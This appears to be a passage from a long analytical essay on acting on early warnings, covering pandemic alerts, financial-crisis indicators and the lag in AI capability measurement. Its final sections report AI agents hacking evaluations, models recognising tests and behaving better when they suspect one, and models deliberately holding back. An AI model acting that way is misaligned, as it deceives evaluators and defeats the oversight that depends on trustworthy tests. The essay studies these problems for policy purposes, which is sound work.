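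The estimate also depends on which measures the modellers move earlier. Knock and colleagues moved only the lockdown, which began after advice had already slowed the spread. The other English model moved that advice as well, which helps explain its larger figure. People also change their behaviour without orders, and the Spanish study counts growing awareness and school closures as part of the response before lockdown. Johns Hopkins' *Differential Effects of Intervention Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States* criticises the American model for lumping different measures together, and says its results apply mainly to dense cities. An earlier lockdown might only have postponed some of the deaths, since Knock and colleagues note that it could have led to a larger second wave.

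None of these estimates shows that officials had enough evidence to act sooner. Three weeks before the Wuhan lockdown was 2 January, when China was about to report 44 unexplained cases to WHO. Closing a city of millions on that evidence would have been extraordinary, so the 95 per cent figure is a poor guide to what a reasonable government could have achieved. One week before the lockdown was 16 January, by which time WHO had said limited spread was possible and Thailand had found a case.

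The English estimate of 23,000 deaths mostly counts deaths from hesitating after the proof had arrived, rather than from waiting for it, because WHO had already called the outbreak a pandemic by 16 March. The inquiry also found that lockdown might have been avoidable if people had been asked to keep their distance and isolate with their households before that date. Social Care Today's *Covid Inquiry* (2025) quotes its description of the "lasting scars" that lockdown left, especially on children. If the inquiry is right, weaker evidence could have justified milder measures that might have made lockdown unnecessary.

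### The pandemic that never came

In February 1976 a soldier died at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, from a type of flu that normally infects pigs. About 230 soldiers had caught the virus, so it could clearly spread between people, and scientists thought it resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic. In March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American. Vaccine takes months to make, so a government that waited for a second outbreak might have had none ready.

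No second outbreak came. By the time vaccinations began on 1 October, the southern hemisphere's winter had passed without one, which was strong evidence that the danger had receded. The government still vaccinated more than 40 million people. It stopped in December after reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder in which the immune system attacks the nerves and can cause paralysis. The vaccine caused about one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or roughly 400 in total. About 30 vaccinated people with the syndrome died.

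If deaths were all that mattered, even a very small chance of a pandemic would have justified the programme. The flu pandemic of 1968 killed about 100,000 Americans. Suppose vaccinating people in advance would have saved half as many lives in a similar pandemic. Accepting 30 deaths from vaccination would then be worthwhile if the chance of a pandemic was above 0.06 per cent. This calculation leaves out the programme's expense, the people who survived with paralysis and the loss of trust. Many health officials believe the programme made Americans wary of flu vaccines for years. Nobody has measured this effect well, but if it put enough people off later vaccines, it could outweigh everything else.

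Richard Neustadt, a political scientist, and Harvey Fineberg, a physician, reviewed the programme for the government in 1978. They criticised officials for deciding in March to inject the vaccine, when only the decision to make it was urgent. They also faulted officials for not settling in advance what evidence would make them reconsider. Albert Sabin, who developed the oral polio vaccine, came to favour storing the vaccine until an outbreak occurred. This would have kept most of the benefit of waiting for more evidence, though vaccinating a country takes weeks and some people would have caught the virus in the meantime.

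### The milder pandemic of 2009

The 2009 H1N1 flu became a pandemic, but a milder one than many had feared. WHO declared an international emergency in April and moved to the top of its six-phase pandemic scale in June. The phases were based on how far a virus had spread, not how ill it made people. Early reports from Mexico overstated the death rate, partly because doctors there had tested mainly the sickest patients. In Wuhan, narrow testing instead hid the size of the outbreak.

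The top phase activated vaccine contracts that several European governments had signed in advance. France ordered 94 million doses and vaccinated fewer than 6 million people. One vaccine, Pandemrix, also increased the risk of narcolepsy, a lifelong sleep disorder. Finnish researchers found about one extra case for every 16,000 children and teenagers who received it.

In 2010 a report for the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe accused WHO of causing unjustified fear and wasting public money. Journalists found that some of the experts behind WHO's flu guidance had taken money from drug companies, and WHO kept the names of its emergency committee members secret until the pandemic was over. Critics also objected that WHO had changed its website's description of pandemics weeks before declaring one, removing a reference to enormous numbers of deaths. In 2011 a review committee chaired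 by Fineberg found no evidence of wrongdoing, but criticised the secrecy and the failure to take proper account of severity.

How needless the alarm over the 2009 H1N1 pandemic looks depends on which death count is used. Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths, but a later model estimated about 284,000, with a range of 152,000 to 575,000. That total is similar to an ordinary year of flu, but with many more young victims. Critics who relied on the confirmed count in 2010 were therefore using a severe undercount. Still, WHO could have reported the virus's spread and severity separately, so that governments did not have to treat a mild pandemic like a deadly one.

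### Alert levels after COVID-19

WHO's members amended the International Health Regulations in June 2024, and the changes took effect for most countries in September 2025, though the United States rejected them. The amendments added a level above the existing international emergency, called a "pandemic emergency". It applies to an international emergency caused by a communicable disease that needs a rapid, coordinated response. The disease must also have spread widely, exceeded the capacity of health systems and caused substantial disruption, or be at high risk of doing so. Because high risk is enough, the director-general can act on a forecast. But the amendments did not add the lower level that the divided emergency committee had asked for in January 2020, so a similarly divided committee would still have no formal alert below a full emergency to choose.

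The Independent Panel had suggested changing the burden of proof instead. It argued that there is a case for assuming a new respiratory pathogen of this kind can spread between people unless the evidence specifically indicates otherwise. This assumption would sometimes be wrong. The H7N9 bird flu, for example, infected people in China from 2013 but rarely spread between them. Isolating a few patients unnecessarily does little harm, so the assumption is a reasonable basis for that precaution, but it could not by itself justify closing a city. In *No time to gamble* (2024), the Panel's former co-chairs warned that at the current rate of change COVID-19 would not be the last pandemic this devastating.

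### How far the comparison with AI goes

A test for dangerous AI can have the same fault as China's first case definition. If evaluators count an attack as AI-assisted only when investigators recover the attacker's conversation with a model, they will miss most attacks by people who delete their records, so a low count would be weak evidence that the danger is small.

The estimates of lives lost per week of delay don't apply to AI, because they depend on the doubling time of one virus. Health officials in 2020 could draw on earlier outbreaks of flu and SARS, whereas nobody has seen an AI catastrophe. Once China had published the genome, laboratories around the world could test for the virus without anyone's permission, but outsiders can't test an unreleased AI model unless its developer gives them access.

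Restricting AI also means losing some of its benefits, whereas a virus has none to lose. False alarms about epidemics are also easier to recognise than false alarms about AI. By the autumn of 1976, months without an outbreak had shown that swine flu was probably not spreading, and they would have shown this even if nobody had been vaccinated. A government that keeps an AI model off the market may never learn whether the model would have done harm, so it needs another way to find out, such as testing the model under controlled conditions while the restriction lasts.

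## Why did early signs of the 2007–2009 financial crisis not lead to action?

In the early 2000s, banks in the United States and elsewhere lent heavily to people buying homes. House prices kept rising, so borrowers who struggled to repay could usually sell or refinance, and lenders lost little. When US prices fell, losses spread to banks around the world that had bought investments based on American mortgages. Lenders stopped trusting one another, and the panic caused a deep recession. Some economists had warned years earlier that the financial system was becoming fragile, and some of their evidence was public and measurable.

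### Two warnings and the replies

One warning came from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. In *Asset prices, financial and monetary stability*, Borio and Lowe (2002) tested whether a few simple indicators could have predicted 38 banking crises in 34 countries between 1970 and 1999, using only data up to the year in question. The best single indicator was the credit gap, which measures how far private borrowing, as a share of national income (GDP), has risen above its long-term trend. Several years of fairly fast lending can raise the gap as much as one year of very fast lending. A gap above 4 percentage points preceded or coincided with 79 per cent of the crises, and gave a false alarm about 18 per cent of the time.

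Borio and Lowe argued that central banks should sometimes raise interest rates during a boom in credit and asset prices, even when inflation is low. They did not forecast a crash in the United States. Borio and White (2004) developed the BIS case in *Whither monetary and financial stability*, which they had presented in August 2003 at Jackson Hole, the Federal Reserve's yearly meeting in Wyoming.

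Critics doubted that anyone could identify a dangerous boom in time. They also said that a small rise in interest rates might achieve nothing and a large one might cause a recession. And if a central bank did prevent a crisis, the public would see only slower growth and blame the bank for it. Borio and Lowe replied that failing to act was the more harmful error, because mild restraint was unlikely to end a healthy boom and ignoring an unhealthy one could be disastrous. They accepted that a central bank might want to be almost certain before raising rates. But they thought bank supervisors could act on weaker evidence, because people would complain less about a needless tightening of banking rules.

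Two years later, Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), argued at Jackson Hole that the way investment managers were paid encouraged them to take hidden risks, because they gained more from good results than they lost from bad ones (Rajan 2005, in *The Greenspan Era*). For example, a manager could sell guarantees against a borrower's default and collect the premiums for years. The manager would appear to beat rivals without taking extra risk, until the borrower defaulted. Managers also had a reason to copy one another, since nobody would single them out for losses that everyone had made.

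Some of Rajan's evidence was measurable. US banks' earnings had become more volatile over twenty years, and banks in several rich countries were no further from default than before. But Rajan admitted that nobody would know whether the worries were serious "until the system has been tested". He thought a catastrophic meltdown was still unlikely, though perhaps more likely than in the past. He argued that policymakers could not keep using uncertainty as a reason not to act if the losses from inaction could be large enough. The threshold C/(eL) follows the same reasoning, since a large loss justifies acting on a small probability. One modest proposal was to make managers keep part of their pay, perhaps a tenth, in the funds they ran until a year after they left.

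Donald Kohn, a governor of the Federal Reserve, replied at the same session in *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper* (Kohn, 2005). He pointed out that output and inflation in industrial economies had been much steadier for twenty years. Between 2001 and 2003, share prices had fallen sharply and defaults had risen, yet lenders had kept lending. Japan, which still relied on the traditional banking that Rajan considered safer, had suffered the worst financial strains of any industrial economy. Kohn also feared that rules on pay would backfire. A 1993 change in US tax law had encouraged companies to pay executives in stock options, which some people blamed for later failures of corporate governance.

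Kohn's evidence was at least as verifiable as Rajan's, since anyone could check that the economy had been stable, but it was weak evidence against a rare disaster. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a fragile financial system has a crisis in 5 per cent of years and a sound one in 1 per cent. The chance of ten calm years in a row is then 60 per cent in the fragile system and 90 per cent in the sound one. Someone who initially thought the system was equally likely to be fragile or sound should still see a 40 per cent chance that it is fragile after those ten years. The shock of 2001–03 was more informative than a quiet year, but it mainly hit shares, and Rajan had said in his speech that a shock to credit might do more damage.

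### Was the evidence missing or ignored?

In 2011, the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office examined why the fund had not clearly warned its members. It concluded that a lack of data was a problem but not a core reason. In April 2008, IMF staff estimated that financial-sector losses might reach $1 trillion, without access to any data they had previously lacked. They had ignored or misread much of the data they already had, including figures on credit growth and household debt. They had also warned about some emerging economies based on more limited data.

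The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office blamed groupthink among economists who believed that a major crisis was unlikely in a rich country with sophisticated markets. Staff were reluctant to challenge the American and British authorities, who knew their own banks better, and several senior people said that strong dissent could "ruin one's career". The IMF's financial stability reports did mention many of the relevant risks, but in general terms and beside reassuring headlines. Nobody at the IMF followed up Rajan's speech, although he was its chief economist. The most common explanation was that staff had considered the danger improbable, and some people mentioned a turf dispute over who should lead on financial matters.

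One mistake was relying on a lagging indicator. In April 2006 the IMF noted that risky types of mortgage were spreading in the United States, but expected little damage to the financial sector, partly because few borrowers had defaulted in the past. Defaults were low while house prices rose, and would increase only after the danger had arrived.

The IMF was willing to act on soft evidence about a danger that fitted its view of the world. Throughout these years it warned that investors might suddenly abandon the dollar, a forecast that also relied on judgement. In the crisis, investors bought dollars for safety instead. Yet the IMF discounted better evidence about a danger that did not fit its view, so its mistake was not simply to demand too much proof.

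Some evidence was missing. Stress tests at the time, which estimated how banks would cope with a shock, could not capture the risks of complex new investments or the way one bank's trouble would spread to others. Borio and Lowe had to use share prices instead of property prices because most countries had no long record of property prices. The IMF's reviewers also acknowledged having the benefit of hindsight, which makes it easier to pick the right warning out of many.

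The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in January 2011 that the crisis was avoidable and that people in finance and government had ignored or discounted the warning signs. Only six of its ten members supported the report. Three dissenters, Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas, instead listed ten causes in *Causes of the Financial and Economic Crisis*, and Thomas told Congress that each was necessary and that together they were sufficient. According to Courthouse News, the three complained that the majority had confused everything that went wrong with what caused the crisis. The fourth dissenter, Peter Wallison, mainly blamed the government's housing policy. In *The Crisis Commission's Failure* (RealClearMarkets, 2011), he called the majority's report a narrative that did not explain the causes.

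These disagreements weaken the claim that officials ignored obvious signs. A fact works as a warning only if someone connects it to the danger, and ten commissioners could not agree on those connections even after the crisis. But the first two causes on the three dissenters' list are a credit bubble and a housing bubble. An official in 2005 who did not know exactly how a crisis would start could still have noticed that borrowing had grown unusually fast.

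### How economists score a warning

Borio and Lowe compared their indicators by the noise-to-signal ratio, a measure they took from a 1999 paper by Graciela Kaminsky and Carmen Reinhart:

noise-to-signal ratio = (share of calm periods with an alarm) / (share of crises with an alarm).

A ratio of 1 means the indicator is useless, and lower is better. The ratio is roughly the inverse of an alarm's likelihood ratio. The table gives Borio and Lowe's results for crises up to a year ahead, with some of the false-alarm rates calculated from their ratios.

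| Alarm | Crises caught | False alarms | Noise-to-signal ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Credit grew by more than 10% in a year, after inflation | 68% | 27% | 0.39 |
| Credit gap above 4 points | 79% | 18% | 0.24 |
| Credit gap above 10 points | 37% | 7% | 0.18 |
| Credit gap above 4 points and share prices 40% above trend | 42% | 5% | 0.13 |

Even after a good alarm, a crisis in the coming year is unlikely. There were 38 crises in roughly 1,000 country-years, a base rate of about 4 per cent a year. An alarm with a noise-to-signal ratio of 0.24 raises the probability to about 14 per cent, and one with a ratio of 0.13 raises it to about 23 per cent.

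The indicator with the lowest ratio isn't always the most useful, because the ratio doesn't reflect how much harm a missed crisis or a needless response would do. Comparing the second and last rows of the table shows that, over 1,000 country-years, the credit gap alone would catch about 14 more crises than the combined alarm and raise about 125 more false alarms, or nine for each extra crisis. If the alarm only prompts supervisors to inspect banks' lending more closely, nine needless inspections are worth accepting for advance notice of a crisis, but nine false alarms would be far too many if the response to each one caused a recession.

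Economists also compare indicators by the area under the ROC curve, which plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate at every cutoff. The area is 0.5 for an indicator with no predictive value and 1 for a perfect one. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen reading from before a crisis is higher than a randomly chosen reading from a calm period. Joining the points that Borio and Lowe report gives a rough area of 0.81 for the credit gap and 0.73 for a single year's credit growth. People can use the area to compare indicators before they agree on how bad each kind of error is. But the area includes cutoffs that nobody would choose, so an indicator with a larger area can still be worse at the cutoff a regulator needs.

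Neither score measures whether the warning comes early enough to use. In *Improving EWIs for banking crises*, a 2012 draft of their work on this problem, Drehmann and Juselius wanted an indicator to be precise, arrive at the right time and give stable signals. The published version, *Evaluating early warning indicators of banking crises* (2014), found that two indicators performed best. The credit gap was best at longer horizons, while the debt service ratio, the share of income that borrowers spend on interest and repayments, did better closer to a crisis.

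Coudert and Idier (2017) argue that regulators need one to three years' warning of a crisis to raise banks' capital requirements in time. If regulators raise the requirements just before a crisis, banks may cut lending when that would do the economy the most harm. A regulator who needs two years to act should therefore prefer the credit gap, even if the debt service ratio is more accurate six months before a crisis.

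### Turning the credit gap into a rule

After the crisis, the world's main bank regulators agreed a set of rules called Basel III. They included a countercyclical capital buffer, which is extra capital that banks build up during a credit boom and can use to absorb losses when it ends. Capital here means money from shareholders and retained profits, which a bank does not have to repay. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) made the credit gap a common starting point for deciding how large the buffer should be. If the gap is G percentage points, then

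buffer = 0 when G is 2 or less,

buffer = 2.5% × (G − 2)/8 when G is between 2 and 10,

buffer = 2.5% when G is 10 or more.

The percentages are shares of risk-weighted assets, a total in which a bank's riskier loans count for more. Regulators find the trend with a statistical filter that fits a smooth line to the data and gives more weight to recent years.

In the first quarter of 2006, private credit in Britain was £1,708 billion and yearly GDP was £1,271 billion, a ratio of 134.3 per cent. The trend was 128.1 per cent, so the gap was 6.2 points. The formula gives a buffer of 2.5% × (6.2 − 2)/8, or about 1.3 per cent. A bank with £100 billion of risk-weighted assets would have needed £1.3 billion of extra capital. Regulators give banks up to 12 months' notice of an increase, so the table shows when each buffer would have taken effect if the rule had existed.

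| Quarter | British credit gap | Buffer from the formula | In force after 12 months' notice |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Third quarter of 2004 | 2.8 | 0.25% | Third quarter of 2005 |
| Third quarter of 2005 | 4.4 | 0.75% | Third quarter of 2006 |
| First quarter of 2006 | 6.2 | 1.3% | First quarter of 2007 |
| Third quarter of 2006 | 10.0 | 2.5% | Third quarter of 2007 |

The Basel Committee dates the start of Britain's crisis to the third quarter of 2007, so the full buffer would have arrived just in time. But the Committee set the upper limit at 10 partly so that the buffer would reach its maximum before crises like this one, so this isn't an independent test of the formula. Borio and Lowe's threshold of 4 points is a fairer test because they published it in 2002. On the Committee's later figures, the gap had passed 4 in the United States by 2001 and passed it in Britain in 2005.

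Once the crisis began, a regulator who followed the formula mechanically would have demanded the maximum buffer just when banks needed to use it. Credit shrinks slowly and GDP can fall fast, so Britain's gap kept growing and reached 23.8 points in early 2009. The Committee therefore tells regulators to use judgement and lets them release the buffer immediately.

### What can go wrong with the indicator

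The credit gap can stay at a warning level for many years before a crisis. The US gap was above 2 points every year from 1999 to 2007. In 2005, a banker could have pointed out that the warning had been wrong for six years, and a politician would have found it hard to defend requiring extra capital that nobody had yet needed. Australia's gap was above 10 points from 2004 to 2008, yet the country had no systemic banking crisis.

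The indicator also missed some crises completely. Germany's gap averaged −11 points and Japan's −6 in the year before their crises, both of which the Committee classes as having come from abroad. In Germany's case, the indicator measured lending within the country, so it did not capture the American investments that German banks had bought.

The credit-to-GDP gap is also unreliable when estimated in real time. Rochelle Edge and Ralf Meisenzahl showed in 2011 that revisions to the US gap were as large as the gap itself. Most of the revision came from the trend, because new data change the filter's estimate of the trend in earlier years. In 2006, for instance, nobody could know whether rapid borrowing was an excess or the start of a permanently higher trend.

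This objection is serious for measuring how much credit is excessive, but matters less for predicting crises. Borio and Lowe tested the gap using the trend as it would have looked at the time, so their hit rate already reflects errors in the trend, though not later corrections to the underlying data. *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers*, a reply to critics of the Basel guide, accepts that many of the criticisms have merit but says some misunderstand the indicator's role. It defends the gap as a robust single indicator of growing financial weakness across many countries and crises.

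The record is also short, with 30 of 38 crises caught (79 per cent). If the crises were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 64 to 89 per cent. But crises often spread from one country to another, as they did in Asia in 1997, so these 38 provide less information than 38 independent crises would. Because Borio and Lowe tried many cutoffs and combinations on the same data, the best ones probably look more accurate than they are.

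### A buffer that does not wait for the signal

The Basel Committee originally wanted the threshold high enough that banks would need no extra capital in normal times. Many regulators have since chosen a "positive neutral" approach, in which banks hold some of the countercyclical buffer even when no indicator suggests danger, and regulators can release it in any crisis. The Bank of England, for example, aims for 2 per cent in normal conditions. In 2022 the Basel Committee endorsed the approach as an option for national regulators.

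The COVID-19 pandemic strengthened the case for building bank capital buffers early. In March 2020, several regulators released their buffers so that banks could keep lending. Countries that had waited for a credit boom before building a buffer had none to release, and they could not have predicted the pandemic from credit data.

A permanent buffer removes the detection delay, but banks and their customers pay for it every year. Crises started in about 4 per cent of years in Borio and Lowe's sample. At that rate, a permanent buffer is worth having if it saves more than about 27 times its yearly cost in each crisis. For a buffer that applies only after a credit-gap alarm, the threshold falls to about seven times its yearly cost because crises are more likely in those years, but it gives no protection in crises that the alarm misses. Regulators can combine the two by requiring a modest buffer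 at all times and a larger one during a boom.

### How much of this applies to AI?

Kohn's inference from calm years is just as weak for AI. If a dangerous capability would cause a catastrophe in only a few per cent of years, several years of widespread use without a catastrophe are weak evidence that the capability doesn't exist. A developer could also repeat the IMF's error over mortgages by reporting that few customers have misused its models, when that figure comes from older models or from a period when no one made a determined attempt to break the safeguards.

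The scoring methods are much harder to apply to AI. Economists had data on about 1,000 country-years and 38 crises, so they could estimate how often the credit gap gives false alarms and how often it catches crises. There has been no AI catastrophe, so nobody can calculate a hit rate, a noise-to-signal ratio or an area under the ROC curve for any indicator of one. The Basel Committee could check its limits of 2 and 10 against past crises, but a company that announces it will add safeguards when a model passes a certain test score has to choose that score by judgement.

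Smaller AI harms are a partial exception, because fraud and cyberattacks happen often enough that researchers could check which test results preceded a rise in them, if victims reported them consistently. Even if the tests predicted these harms well, that would not prove that they predict much larger ones, just as the stock market's fall in 2001 did not show how banks would cope with a collapse in credit.

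Justifying a permanent buffer takes less evidence, because a regulator needs to know only roughly how often crises happen, what they cost and how much the buffer would help. Regulators can estimate the frequency of banking crises from history, but the frequency of an AI catastrophe is a guess. People who disagree about it will also disagree about how much permanent protection is justified.

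## How far behind AI capabilities do the measurements run?

Careful measurements of AI tend to come late, and quick ones are harder to interpret. A controlled trial can take most of a year, and by then people are using newer systems. A developer can measure how well a new model predicts text long before releasing it, but nobody knows exactly which dangerous skills a model with a given score will have.

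### A trial that stopped working

METR's 2025 trial of AI tools for programmers went out of date quickly. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 tasks they planned to do in their own open-source projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. The programmers expected AI to save them 24 per cent of their time, and afterwards they believed it had saved 20 per cent, but tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI.

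In August 2025 METR began a second trial, using newer tools, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. It published the results in February 2026 (METR, 2026).

| Group | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| First trial, February to June 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

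Both later results are consistent with AI making no difference. But METR thinks the true time savings were probably larger, because some programmers refused to take part and 30 to 50 per cent of those who did said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. Programmers who ran several AI agents at once also had trouble recording how long each task took.

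Suppose a programmer has ten equally long tasks, and AI saves 10 per cent of the time on eight of them and 80 per cent on the other two, or 24 per cent overall. If the programmer keeps those two out of the trial, METR would measure a saving of only 10 per cent. As AI improves, people will probably hold back more tasks, so trials like this would underestimate the time saved by a wider margin.

METR is considering several replacements. Assigning each programmer to work either with or without AI throughout would stop them from picking tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join. Giving everyone the same tasks would make the work less realistic. Questionnaires and records of how people use AI are quicker but provide weaker evidence. In February 2026, METR's latest reliable result still covered tools from eight to twelve months earlier.

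### Tests that run out of hard tasks

METR's best-known measure avoids the need for volunteers to give up AI. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks that the model completes half the time. Evaluators time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and let the model attempt the same ones. They then fit a curve such as

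probability of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With a β of 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon would complete 80 per cent of four-hour tasks.

The estimate depends on having tasks that the model fails, because results from a model that solves almost everything contain little information about where its limit is. Most of the tasks behind METR's original estimates took people eight hours or less, so METR released a set with longer tasks at the end of January 2026. Five weeks later, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) described the measure as nearly saturated. METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66. In March, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55.

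According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the time horizon had been doubling every four months. At that rate, the interval for Mythos Preview covers almost 11 months of progress. If a rule required a safeguard once a model's time horizon reached 40 hours, the test could not have shown whether Mythos Preview had reached that threshold.

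The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent, but a systematic error in the completion times could make the horizons 2.3 times too high or too low. With a four-month doubling time, a rule tied to a fixed horizon could therefore take effect about five months early or late.

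Equal steps on METR's scale also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as those taking 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

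Longer tasks also take longer to prepare. If evaluators want 20 tasks that each take 40 hours, and have three people do each one, they need 2,400 hours of skilled work, more than a year for one person. A horizon that doubles every four months would grow from 16 hours to 40 in just over five months. Cotra notes that evaluators have more often guessed the human times for long tasks instead of measuring them, so the evidence gets weaker as the models improve.

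In November 2026 METR published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that progress in these capabilities was also becoming harder to measure. The models were weaker where success depends on judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

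Tests can also exaggerate what models can do. METR's *Notes* describes a study of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems with automatic tests. The people who maintain the software would have rejected about half of the AI-written solutions that passed. According to the blog Entropic Thoughts, the 50 per cent horizon fell from 50 minutes to 8 when success meant that a maintainer would accept the code. The blog also saw no improvement in acceptance rates since early 2025, although METR had drawn a slightly rising line through the same data. The models received no human feedback, so the study probably understates what they can do with a person's help. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June also found that agents had hacked the evaluation in several apparently successful runs on long tasks.

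### What a failed test leaves open

A model that completes a task without cheating has the capability, but one that fails may only have lacked the right tools, the right instructions or enough attempts. If a model writes a working attack in 2 per cent of its attempts, a tester who lets it try ten times will see ten failures 82 per cent of the time, but an attacker who lets it try 200 times will almost certainly get a working attack. As a rule of thumb, no successes in n attempts is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 3/n, so even after 50 failures in a row, the true rate could still be about 6 per cent.

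Better tools can also raise the score of a model that has not changed. GPT-4 Turbo solved 1.3 per cent of the problems in the original SWE-bench when researchers only gave it the relevant files. In 2024 a Princeton team built software that let the same model search a project, edit files and run code, and the model then solved 12.5 per cent. Anyone who tested the model before that software existed would have greatly underestimated what it could do.

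Further training can raise a model's score again. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released on 26 December 2024, scores 133. DeepSeek-R1, which the company trained from the same base model and released 25 days later, scores 140, and an updated version from May 2025 scores 142. The best models on the index were gaining 14 points a year, so the first jump equalled almost six months of progress at the frontier. DeepSeek had also published V3's weights, so other people with enough computing power could train it further. A regulator who approved that release because V3 had failed a test for a dangerous capability could not have withdrawn the weights if R1 then passed it.

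A failed test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. The gap between that bound and the model's actual ability depends on how hard the testers tried and what people invent later. Evaluators can narrow the gap by giving the model good tools and many attempts, but they cannot test it with tools that do not exist yet.

### Models that recognise tests

Some tests give a model a chance to misbehave and examine what it does. Their results are harder to trust if the model suspects it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in such a test in 96 per cent of cases. In its system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which describes how the company tested the model, OpenAI also reported more signs that the model knew when it was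 being tested.

Researchers at METR examined 19 alignment tests, which are designed to detect misbehaviour, and 36 capability tests. They found in November 2026 that recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February had already concluded that AI systems can choose to behave better in tests, and that they do so.

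Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5 per cent of models are dangerous, that a test catches 90 per cent of the dangerous models that don't recognise it as a test, and that harmless models always pass. The table shows how much a pass lowers the probability that a model is dangerous if dangerous models behave well whenever they recognise the test.

| How often a dangerous model recognises the test | Dangerous models caught | Probability of danger after a pass |
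|---:|---:|---:|
| Never | 90% | 0.5% |
| 50% of the time | 45% | 2.8% |
| 96% of the time | 3.6% | 4.8% |

In the last row, a pass is almost worthless as evidence. This is a pessimistic reading of the British figure, since suspicion of a test doesn't always change how a model behaves. But outsiders who see only the good result cannot tell whether the model changed its behavior.

A bad result is still much more informative than a good one, but it can also mislead, because a model that thinks a contrived scene is fiction may do things in it that it would not do to a real person. In capability tests, it matters less whether the model recognizes that it is being tested, because this affects the score only if the model deliberately holds back. METR has improved the automated monitors it uses to detect models holding back.

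METR is considering more realistic simulations, but doesn't know whether they are feasible. It may also study how companies could track real cases of worrying behaviour. Those records would avoid the problem of artificial tests, but they would show the behaviour only after it had happened.

### Pretraining loss, the earliest number

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of a very large body of text. Its loss is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability it assigned to the piece that came next. If q is always one quarter, the loss is about 1.39 and the perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, is 4. Lower loss and perplexity mean better predictions.

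In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's own figures and proposed that AI companies use this measure to compare their progress and set shared safety standards. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed the 13 models in the data, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and then by 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. The yearly improvement in perplexity rose from about 2 per cent to 14 per cent.

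A developer knows a model's loss before training ends, so no other measure discussed here necessarily changes earlier. Loss was therefore a leading indicator for OpenAI. But the company did not publish its figures until 22 November, about nine months after the turning point, so the public learned of the change after several of the models were already in use.

People also disagree about what the acceleration means. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, then fixed the problem and benefited from two years of research at once. If so, the rapid fall may not last. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports a concern that a change in how the models split text into pieces could distort the comparison. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement.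 Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI's test sample was small.

Loss has failed as a guide to capability. Mowshowitz points out that it hardly changed between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Epoch AI's index rose by 27 points between the same two models, mainly because of reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards the model for good answers. A regulator who watched only loss would have seen little progress for almost three years. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the similar example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149.

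In 2026 the same regulator would have seen a sudden acceleration that capability indices did not show. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a hypothesis that METR offered in a note of 5 December. Models differ in how well they use longer outputs, METR suggests, so better prediction does not raise every model's scores equally. Patel (2026) notes that even models with nearly identical loss can perform very differently on a particular task. Danger usually depends on particular tasks, such as finding security flaws.

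Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki in December with Anthropic's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss "an excellent research tool" but objects to basing a limit on it. He argues that loss doesn't capture much of what makes models capable, and that companies could easily game it. A limit would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which, as Lorica notes, has alignment problems of its own. Meanwhile, they could look for better training methods to use once the limit was lifted.

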